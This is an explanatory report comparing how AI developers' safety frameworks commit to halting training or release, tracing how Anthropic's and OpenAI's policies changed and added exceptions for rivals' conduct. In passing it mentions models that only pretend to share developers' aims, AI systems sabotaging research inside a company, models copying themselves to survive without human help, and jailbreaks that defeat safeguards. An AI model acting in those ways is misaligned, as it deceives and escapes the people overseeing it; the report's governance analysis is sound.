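# Commitments to halt AI training or release, and exceptions for what rivals do: a comparison across developers

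## What a halt commitment is and how to tell a firm one from a weak one

A halt commitment is a promise by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to stop training, using or releasing a model while required safeguards are missing. Developers make these promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which abilities of a model are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. Frameworks most often cover helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

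Commitments to halt vary in strength. A company may promise to halt a release but not training, leave the decision to its chief executive, or reserve the right to relax its rules once a rival has released something equally dangerous. A commitment is binding if outsiders can check its trigger, its exceptions are narrow, and the developer would face consequences for dropping or reinterpreting it. It is escapable if the developer can avoid halting without violating its text. Whether the frameworks are becoming more binding or easier to escape depends on the details of their wording.

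### Why developers began publishing frameworks in 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary pledges on AI risk from the leading companies. On 19 September, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy built around a promise to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic explains that it did so because it thought such a protocol was key to managing the risks of more capable systems, and wanted every frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) to adopt one. The British government was advocating the same approach.

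A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, made the general case for conditional halts in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It addressed both people who thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium, and people who thought it too early to worry and wanted to keep building. Under a conditional halt, development stops if tests find dangerous abilities and otherwise continues, which gives each group some of what it wants. METR conceded that this arrangement depends on the quality of the tests. A test can miss a dangerous ability, leaving the first group without the protection it wanted, or keep raising false alarms and stop work that the second group considers harmless.

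METR also hoped that writing a framework would force companies to decide which protections to build first, and that regulators could later adopt the procedures that had worked. It did not expect that voluntary promises alone would contain the risks.

### From capability threshold to safeguard

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability. The developer commits to applying specified safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, once the model reaches that level. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do with it, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves who could copy and run it. A halt commitment usually applies when a model has reached the threshold and the developer cannot supply the safeguards.

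The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this structure an "if-then commitment". Pistillo (2025) points out in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that capability stands in for risk here. A developer can test what a model is able to do far more easily than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so it presumes that above a certain level of capability the risk is unacceptable without protection.

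In 2023, METR gave the example of a language model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a bioweapon. Its developer would need to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and that nobody could steal the weights and get round the restrictions. The developer must not deploy the model, even internally, unless it can control the model's users. If it cannot protect the weights, it must lock them up as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is adequate. With both protections in place it can carry on, which matters because the same abilities are likely to be useful in medicine. METR also imagined abilities for which no adequate protection yet exists, such as automating AI research and so setting off a rapid acceleration, and suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause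 in such cases.

### The Seoul commitments

For eight months, companies adopted frameworks individually. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined in February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

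Each original signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies are to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to develop and deploy further only if they assess that the remaining risk stays below those thresholds. The halt clause, in paragraph IV, applies in extreme cases, when no mitigation would hold the risks under those levels. Companies then promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

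The wording is strong because it covers building a model as well as releasing it and makes no exception for what rivals do. Its weakness is that each company picks its own threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and then judges whether a model has crossed it and whether the mitigations are good enough. The text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it does not name an assessor. Companies may also define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or "other relevant risk factors", so a company could define one by comparison with rivals' models.

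The commitments are legally voluntary. The text sets no penalty for breaking them, and signatories may change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. In the government's press release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt and added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". A voluntary public promise can still have legal consequences. A legal commentary, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the US Federal Trade Commission could enforce the White House pledges of July 2023. But enforcement requires someone to notice a breach, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor those pledges. The Seoul text also depends on the companies' own reporting.

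Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul promise to keep, and the easiest for outsiders to check. Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories with nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither.

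### Training, internal use and release

The phrase "develop or deploy" covers three separate decisions. Halting release prevents customers from misusing a model, but staff can still use it and a thief could still steal it from the company's servers. Halting internal use stops the company's staff and automated systems from running the model, for instance to write code or do research. Halting training stops the company from making the model or a more capable successor. METR gives two reasons to halt training. The first is that continuing is hazardous when weak security could let someone steal dangerous weights. The second is that developers can detect and correct some faults only during training, such as a model that merely pretends to share their aims.

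By METR's count in December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for release, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere had neither. METR's comparison does not list internal use separately, and the Seoul signatories left "deploy" undefined. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is clearer because it names development, placing on the market and use separately.

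The count is also generous, since it includes Nvidia on the basis of a line about mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies more harshly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. No company scored above 50 per cent for having a clear policy to put development on hold when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. These grades reflect the graders' judgment of documents, and a company might behave better or worse than its document. Past conduct gives no great reason for optimism. According to evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies had kept earlier voluntary pledges unevenly and did worst on securing model weights, the safeguard whose absence most directly calls for a halt of training.

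### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk from a developer's model, whatever other models exist. A developer that ties its halt to absolute risk must stop at the same point whether its rivals are careful or reckless.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. A developer that ties its halt to marginal risk may have to stop in March but be free to continue in April if a rival releases something similar in between.

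Marginal risk is usually easier to measure and is not suspect in itself, but much depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several: human performance on the same task, the technology of an earlier year such as 2023, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Unlike the technology of 2023, a competitor's model is a baseline that can shift. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it may cut safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

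The argument for the competitor baseline is that withholding a dangerous tool protects hardly anyone if an equal one is already available, while safeguards take time and money. This argument is most convincing for deliberate misuse of a rival's model that everyone knows about and can easily get. It is much weaker for accidents, which grow with the number of people using risky models, and weakest for loss of control, where each additional unsafe model is another chance for something to go wrong. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that the total risk can also climb to an unacceptable level even if each model looks safe next to those already available.

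### Six questions to ask of a clause

1. What stops? It may be training, internal use, release or some combination. A clause confined to release lets the developer keep building the model and using it.

2. What triggers the stop? Outsiders need to be able to check both halves of the trigger, the ability and the missing safeguard. British government guidance, which Pistillo cites, asks for thresholds on which observers with the same information would agree. Most frameworks fall well short of that. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "meaningful uplift" with no indication of how much is meaningful, and on measurable standards for safeguards against misuse no company scored above 10 per cent.

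3. Who decides? A chief executive who decides alone also answers for the revenue that a halt would cost. In many frameworks Stelling and colleagues could not tell who had the final say or a veto, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

4. Which exceptions exist? A competitor exception lets a developer relax its own requirements because of what a rival has done. A competitor-dependent duty has a similar effect by another route: the developer must hold back only if its rivals are behind or are also careful. The idea is as old as the frameworks. METR advised in 2023 that a developer might keep scaling if others' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other means of preventing them, including lobbying for regulation. It attached a stiff condition, that the developer tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was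 no longer safe. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six frameworks out of thirteen that referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors.

5. What permits resumption? A halt might end when named safeguards pass a named test, or it might end when the developer feels satisfied. If the framework never said what adequate safeguards would look like, only the developer's satisfaction is left.

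6. How easily can the developer rewrite the clause? All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, and with a science this young they have to. METR's original advice was that changes should not be rushed or opaque. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that without a log of changes outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from retreat.

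Two invented clauses show how much halt commitments can differ in firmness. The firm one reads: "We will stop training, using and releasing a model if our outside auditor finds that it meets the bioweapons threshold in Annex A and that any safeguard in Annex B has failed its test. We will make no exceptions, and the halt will last until the auditor publicly confirms that every safeguard passes. Any change to this clause will take effect twelve months after we announce it."

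The weak one reads, "If we conclude that a model may pose unacceptable risks, our leadership may consider delaying its release, in light of the practices of other developers, until it is satisfied that the risks are appropriate, and we may update this policy at any time."

| Question | Firm clause | Weak clause |
|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Training, internal use and release | Possibly release; training and internal use go on |
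| What triggers the stop? | Results on two written tests, one of ability and one of safeguards | The company's own conclusion about "unacceptable" risk |
| Who decides? | An outside auditor | The company's leadership |
| Which exceptions exist? | None | Whatever rivals' practices the leadership finds relevant |
| What permits resumption? | The auditor's public confirmation | The leadership's satisfaction |
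| How easily can the developer rewrite it? | With twelve months' public notice | At once, without notice |

Under the weak clause, a company that found its model helps people build biological weapons could consider a delay, note that a rival sells something comparable, and release the model the next day without breaking its promise. The same release would breach the firm clause, but that clause sets no penalty, so the harm to the company would be to its reputation unless a law also imposed a penalty.

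The firm clause has a drawback too, because the company could stay stopped for a year over a harmless model if the test in Annex A turns out to be a poor measure of danger. Microsoft gives a similar reason in its framework for preferring qualitative thresholds, which it says leave flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. The reason is fair, but a company that simply did not want to stop could also give it.

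## Anthropic's pause promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had four versions before the company rewrote it in 2026: version 1.0 (19 September 2023), 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025) and 2.2 (14 May 2025) (Anthropic, 2026). All four included the promise to pause. But by May 2025 Anthropic had changed who judged whether a pause was necessary, replaced a narrow exception for reckless rivals with a wider one, and cut back a security standard that could have forced a halt if unmet.

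### What had to stop under the 2023 text

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 covered harmless systems, such as a chess program. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet reliable enough to add much risk. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, directly caused by an AI model.

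Each level required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security against theft of the weights, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures, such as automatic detection of misuse and tests in which experts tried to extract dangerous help, had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models before it could put these safeguards in place. It defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more computing power, so keeping its training runs the same size would not have been enough to count as a pause.

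Anthropic wanted to stop before a model became dangerous. It promised to test for the next danger level each time a model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in method) grew fourfold, and also every three months, to catch improvements made after the main training run. It aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that effective compute would have to grow another sixfold before a model reached the danger level. If a model fell just below the threshold in one round of tests, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next, so it would still be short of that level.

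If a test triggered a warning and the containment measures were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put the containment measures in place. If a model had already passed the level, staff had to lock down the weights at once, and executives would decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale proved more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

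This text is firm by the standards of later frameworks. It covers training, internal use and release, sets a timetable for testing, and ties any restart to stated measures. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The main gap was in defining what would trigger one. The company published five sample tasks and a pass mark for self-copying, but it had not yet published any tests for biological weapons, the danger it expected to meet first, so an outsider could not have known that a model had reached that threshold.

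### Who could decide otherwise

A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was to make sure that the company kept its commitments and to report every quarter to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The 2023 text gave this officer no power to waive a pause. To get out of one, Anthropic had to consult the trust on a change to the policy, get the board's approval, and publish the change before acting on it. This procedure applied even if Anthropic found that a test had been too cautious.

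Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) moved the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They made "the ultimate determination" on whether a model was safely below a capability threshold and, if it was not, on whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the trust before going ahead, but did not need anyone's approval. Either of them could decide what the policy meant where it was unintentionally ambiguous.

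Anthropic also stopped setting its tests in advance. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each set, and that tests written beforehand might miss new risks or be too cautious. Staff instead had to write a case that the model was far enough below the threshold, and if they could not, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. This was stricter than the 2023 rule in one respect, because doubt counted against the model. It was also harder for outsiders to check, because a written case had no fixed pass mark and only had to satisfy the people who read it, including the chief executive.

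Anthropic moved the pause further down its list of responses. When a model needed level 3 protection that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the chief executive and the officer could approve interim measures giving "the same level of assurance", such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, where security was the problem, delete its weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the level 3 security standard was in place. Anthropic said withdrawal and deletion "should rarely be necessary".

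### Two exceptions for reckless rivals

Anthropic's first policy had a competitor exception, and thirteen months later the company adopted a much broader one. Both came before OpenAI adopted its own in 2025.

The 2023 policy's exception appears in its paragraph on amendments. Anthropic expected most amendments to be small, but it could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency. Its example was a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI had to be useful in stopping it. Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. Other emergencies might have qualified, but an ordinary commercial rival with poor safeguards would not easily have fitted the description.

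Under a footnote on measuring risk in the same document, Anthropic could move a model to a lower level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not because of other companies' language models. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and said the fact that other models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". So, except under the emergency clause, Anthropic had to stop at the same point whatever its rivals did.

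Anthropic changed its position in October 2024. A footnote in version 2.0, again attached to the rules for amendments, covers the case where another frontier developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without safeguards equivalent to those Anthropic requires of itself. If that developer's actions posed a serious risk for the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

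| | Emergency clause, September 2023 | Footnote, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct matters? | A "clearly bad actor", for example a rogue state | Any other frontier developer |
| How great must the danger be? | Imminent global catastrophe | A serious risk for the world |
| Why loosen the rules? | AI would help to stop the bad actor | Anthropic would add little to a risk that already exists |
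| What is the government's part? | Anthropic consults it about the loosening | Anthropic lobbies it to regulate |
| What must Anthropic disclose? | Its case for loosening, as far as possible | The overall level of risk, including from its own models |

In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its rules to help defend the world against somebody. By 2024, it could justify loosening them on the grounds that the world was already in danger and one more unsafe model would make little difference, the marginal-risk argument that the 2023 footnote had rejected. The rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold, even if it had released nothing, and Anthropic would have had to judge this from outside the company.

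To lower its safeguards under the 2024 exception, Anthropic would have had to amend the policy, get the board's approval and publish the change before it took effect, so it could not have used the exception in secret. The admission about risk would also have been embarrassing. The exception was still laxer than METR's 2023 advice, because Anthropic promised to lobby if it lowered its safeguards, but not to try lobbying first. The change log in version 2.0 describes what Anthropic considered the most notable changes, including one to the interval between tests, but omits the exception.

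Anthropic continued to measure dangerous abilities without counting rivals' models. For weapons, it compared what attackers could achieve with its model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, so a rival's release could not make the model look harmless. Its test of safeguards was less careful. Version 2.0 required that experts acting as attackers be highly unlikely to get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools", and this wording does not exclude a rival's unguarded model. If such a model were available, weaker safeguards might pass the test without Anthropic having to invoke the exception or admit anything.

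Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, repeats the footnote and the test word for word. There is no sign that Anthropic ever used either exception. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still stated that the situation Anthropic feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

### Requirements that moved by revision

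Anthropic's board could amend the policy at any time, whether or not a rival was acting recklessly. After the first year, Anthropic reported several failures to meet the letter of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the sample tasks for autonomy without amending the policy, though on one reading an amendment was required. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

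Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that it had failed to keep four of its rules, and it judged that the risk had been minimal in every case. Part of its remedy, however, was to relax two of those rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Its reasons were plausible, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests and nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence.

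In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a more prominent promise. In 2023 it had committed to define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model, so that it would always know at what point it would next have to stop. The change log in version 2.2 records that version 2.1 removed this commitment because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

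An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did contain the higher thresholds and that the company had tested the new model against them. The reply is fair about which abilities the policy covers. Version 2.2 has a threshold for models that would substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and two for automated AI research. But it does not specify the safeguards for the higher weapons threshold, which Anthropic left to "a future update". The company therefore knew roughly when it would next have to stop, but had not told the public which safeguards would allow it to resume.

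The revision of 14 May 2025 narrowed the security standard. Version 2.0 required level 3 security to protect model weights against Anthropic's own employees, among others, but excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 widened the exclusion to "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" and counted employees as sophisticated if they had standing access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. Anthropic still promised controls against employees with no such access, who have the least opportunity to steal the weights.

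On 22 May, eight days after this change, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 and its first use of the level 3 protections. The company calls the change a "minor revision". Critics objected at the time that outsiders could not tell how minor it was, because Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees could get access or which systems process model weights. The exclusion might cover a few engineers or most of the technical staff.

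In the policy's change log, Anthropic gives a reason for each kind of danger. For biological weapons, it fears that large numbers of people will get hold of an unguarded model. It considers a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's restrictions across many requests, more likely to cause this than theft, and says the relatively small number of employees capable of theft does not change the risk much. For automated AI research, it worries mostly about sabotage by AI systems inside the company, and such sabotage does not require stealing the weights.

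The argument about biological weapons is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on a number that Anthropic did not give, and a single thief could publish the weights for everyone else to use. The argument that theft hardly matters at the AI research threshold is hard to reconcile with the policy, which requires level 3 security at that threshold.

The public evidence does not settle whether Anthropic lowered its standard because it could not meet it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) shows that the company had started work on the protections before it had a model that needed them. Anthropic presented their use for Opus 4 as a precaution, which its policy allowed even when it was not sure the model required the higher standard. But the same policy treated an inability to rule out danger as equivalent to danger, and an employee who worked on the policy later wrote that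 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. If the older standard had still been in force and Anthropic had fallen short of it, the company would have had to adopt interim measures of equal strength or pause training of comparable models. After the revision, it never had to tell the public whether it met the older standard. The policy permitted this because it required Anthropic to publish a change before it took effect but set no minimum period of notice.

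### The dispute over what staff had promised

After Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause promise in the February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy, people argued about what its staff had led others to believe. One outside critic wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic as Ulysses was bound to the mast. The critic had been pressing them about an apparent broken promise not to advance the state of the art in AI. According to the critic, the employees replied that any such assurance was vague, whereas the scaling policy was an explicit commitment, and they invited the critic to hold the company to it. Another critic wrote that people had relied on the pause promise when making career decisions.

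The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite conceded part of this, writing that the policy had easily given the impression of a commitment to pause unilaterally and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But the employee added that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. In the employee's view, a voluntary pause had never been a main aim of such policies, which were meant to spur work on safeguards and inform regulation.

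This employee also questioned how much staff had promised, having seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. A colleague, whose remark critics quoted most, said they had misread it. The colleague had claimed that the text made clear when Anthropic would pause, not that the text would never change. The critics thought this missed the point, because a company that can rewrite the conditions for a pause whenever they become inconvenient has not committed to pausing. The employee replied that rewriting was far from easy and that the 2026 version had taken a year of effort. Smaller changes came faster, though. Versions 2.1 and 2.2, which dropped the level 4 promise and narrowed the security standard, are six weeks apart.

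The published texts mostly support the critics, though nobody can now check the private conversations. In 2023 Anthropic described its level 3 commitments as "difficult, binding constraints". The 2024 and 2025 versions open by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and neither makes that sentence conditional on what rivals do. Anthropic now writes that the earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, also finds that some measures the old policy presented as unilateral commitments are now only Anthropic's recommendations to the whole industry.

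As the company's defenders can point out, the emergency clause, the 2024 footnote and the amendment procedure were all public and show that the promise was never unconditional. But they do not show that it depended on rivals making the same promise, because Anthropic's default was to stop, and it would have had to amend the policy publicly before doing anything else. Employees who called the policy binding described its main text accurately but left out how the board could change it.

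## OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI adopted a competitor exception on 15 April 2025, six months after Anthropic added a broad one in a footnote. If a rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself, subject to several conditions. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but OpenAI itself judges whether most of them are met. OpenAI can also consider rivals' models when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and the conditions probably do not apply to that decision.

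### The halt rules of 2023 and 2025

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting autonomously. They rated it first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. A model rated critical without safeguards could therefore stay in development if safeguards lowered its rating to high.

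These halts applied as soon as OpenAI forecast that a model would reach the risk level that triggered them. In one of the document's examples, staff predict that a model will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months, and the company stops training it until safeguards are ready. OpenAI exempted work that made a model safer, and described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary. It made no exception for what rivals did. In its February 2025 update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) still gave both limits as current.

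Two months later, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced them with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the risk is cyberattacks, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own before staff use it on a large scale. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

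Taken literally, the wording ends that halt once OpenAI has written a standard, even if OpenAI hasn't met it. A separate rule closes this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. But OpenAI had no Critical standard in 2025, so outsiders could not know what would allow it to resume. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after concluding that its Astra model might already have reached that threshold for cybersecurity.

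The 2025 halt also covers fewer abilities. In 2023 a model was Critical if it could help anyone make a known biological or chemical weapon. Under version 2, the 2025 framework, such a model is only High, so OpenAI can keep developing it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and reclassified a model's ability to survive and copy itself as a research topic, with no halt attached. It also raised the threshold for automated AI research from a system that could do the research without human help to a superhuman research agent or a fivefold acceleration of progress sustained for several months. Only the cybersecurity threshold clearly came down, because a model is now Critical if it can find serious flaws in many well-defended critical systems, rather than in all software.

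OpenAI also changed how it judges safeguards. In 2023, staff were supposed to rerun the tests for dangerous abilities with the model's safeguards switched on. That approach was flawed, as OpenAI now says, because a model can refuse a direct request in a test and still give in to a user who knows how to trick it. Under version 2, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on each safeguard and how well it works. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, welcomed the change but objected that OpenAI doesn't say how much assurance is enough. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" could describe the right standard for any danger, but a company can also lower such a standard without anyone outside noticing.

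### The conditions in section 4.3

The exception is in section 4.3, "Marginal risk". OpenAI reasons that a rival's model without safeguards would raise the risk to the world and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. The exception lets OpenAI change the level of safeguards it requires for models above the High threshold, but it does not affect which models count as dangerous. For biological weapons, OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot move a model back below the threshold.

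Before using the clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI does not explain how it would do this. If the model has been released, OpenAI's staff could test what it can do and how easily its safeguards can be bypassed. If the rival has only developed the model, OpenAI would have to rely on leaks or the rival's own reports. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is narrower than the clause because it mentions only rivals that release a system. Rigorous testing also takes time, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

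The next condition is that lowering the safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This condition matters most, because the exception would do little damage if the risk really didn't increase meaningfully. But the wording is "we assess that", so OpenAI meets the condition by concluding that this is true, even if it is wrong. OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase and does not promise to publish the assessment.

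OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. It does not have to name the rival, describe which safeguards it has weakened or give notice in advance. Outsiders can check a notice once it exists, but if none appears, they cannot tell whether OpenAI has made no adjustment or failed to disclose one. OpenAI's policy already permits the adjustment, whereas Anthropic would have had to amend its policy before using its 2024 exception.

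To avoid what it calls a race to the bottom, OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. Anthropic's exception had no such requirement. The strength of this requirement depends on the rival, since almost any safeguard is more protective than publishing a model's weights with no protection at all. OpenAI makes the comparison itself, though it promises to share information that would validate the result. That promise covers only the comparison, not the assessment of overall risk, and OpenAI does not specify whether it would share the information with the public, a government or other companies. The announcement does not mention the promise to share information.

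OpenAI's general rules on decisions determine who "we" refers to in the clause. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee appoints its members and makes the final decision, with or without consulting them. The board may reverse a decision. Most of this was already in the 2023 version, which also committed OpenAI to having independent third parties audit its test results. Under version 2, outsiders test a model or its safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it.

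Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause can be read this way because a rival's Critical model can trigger the exception, and OpenAI could respond by writing a less demanding Critical standard, which would end its halt sooner. But OpenAI would still have to meet the exception's conditions, and elsewhere the framework calls for "extreme caution" with Critical models and requires extra safeguards for them whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. OpenAI never states whether the exception can shorten a halt.

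### Attackers who can switch

An example shows when lowering safeguards adds to the risk. Suppose 100 attackers want a model's help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of those who try its model, so five succeed. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 40 of the attackers can switch to it. All 40 succeed, as do 3 of the 60 who cannot switch, for a total of 43.

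This is the situation OpenAI describes. Its safeguards used to stop 95 attackers and now stop 57, which is still a lot, and the drop is not OpenAI's fault. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards so that they stop only 60 per cent of the 60 attackers who still face them, 24 of those attackers succeed instead of 3, and the total number of successful attackers rises from 43 to 64.

If *s* of the 100 attackers can switch and OpenAI's safeguards stop a share *b* of the rest, then *s* + (100 − *s*)(1 − *b*) attackers succeed. Lowering *b* from 95 to 60 per cent therefore adds 0.35 × (100 − *s*) successful attackers.

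| Attackers who can switch | Successes if OpenAI stops 95% | Successes if OpenAI stops 60% | Added by relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| 40 | 43 | 64 | 21 |
| 80 | 81 | 88 | 7 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If every attacker can switch to the other model, relaxing adds no risk and OpenAI's argument is right. Otherwise the answer depends on *s*, because some attackers will not have heard of the other model or will lack the hardware to run it. Nobody can observe *s*, and a company that wants to relax has a reason to guess high.

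The rival's model may also be less capable than OpenAI's. Section 4.3 compares models by threshold, and two models can both be above the High threshold even if one is far more capable. One critic of version 2 thought the exception would be easiest to abuse when the competitor is well behind, since attackers who switched to the competitor's model would be getting an inferior tool. Some attackers who would fail with that model would succeed with OpenAI's.

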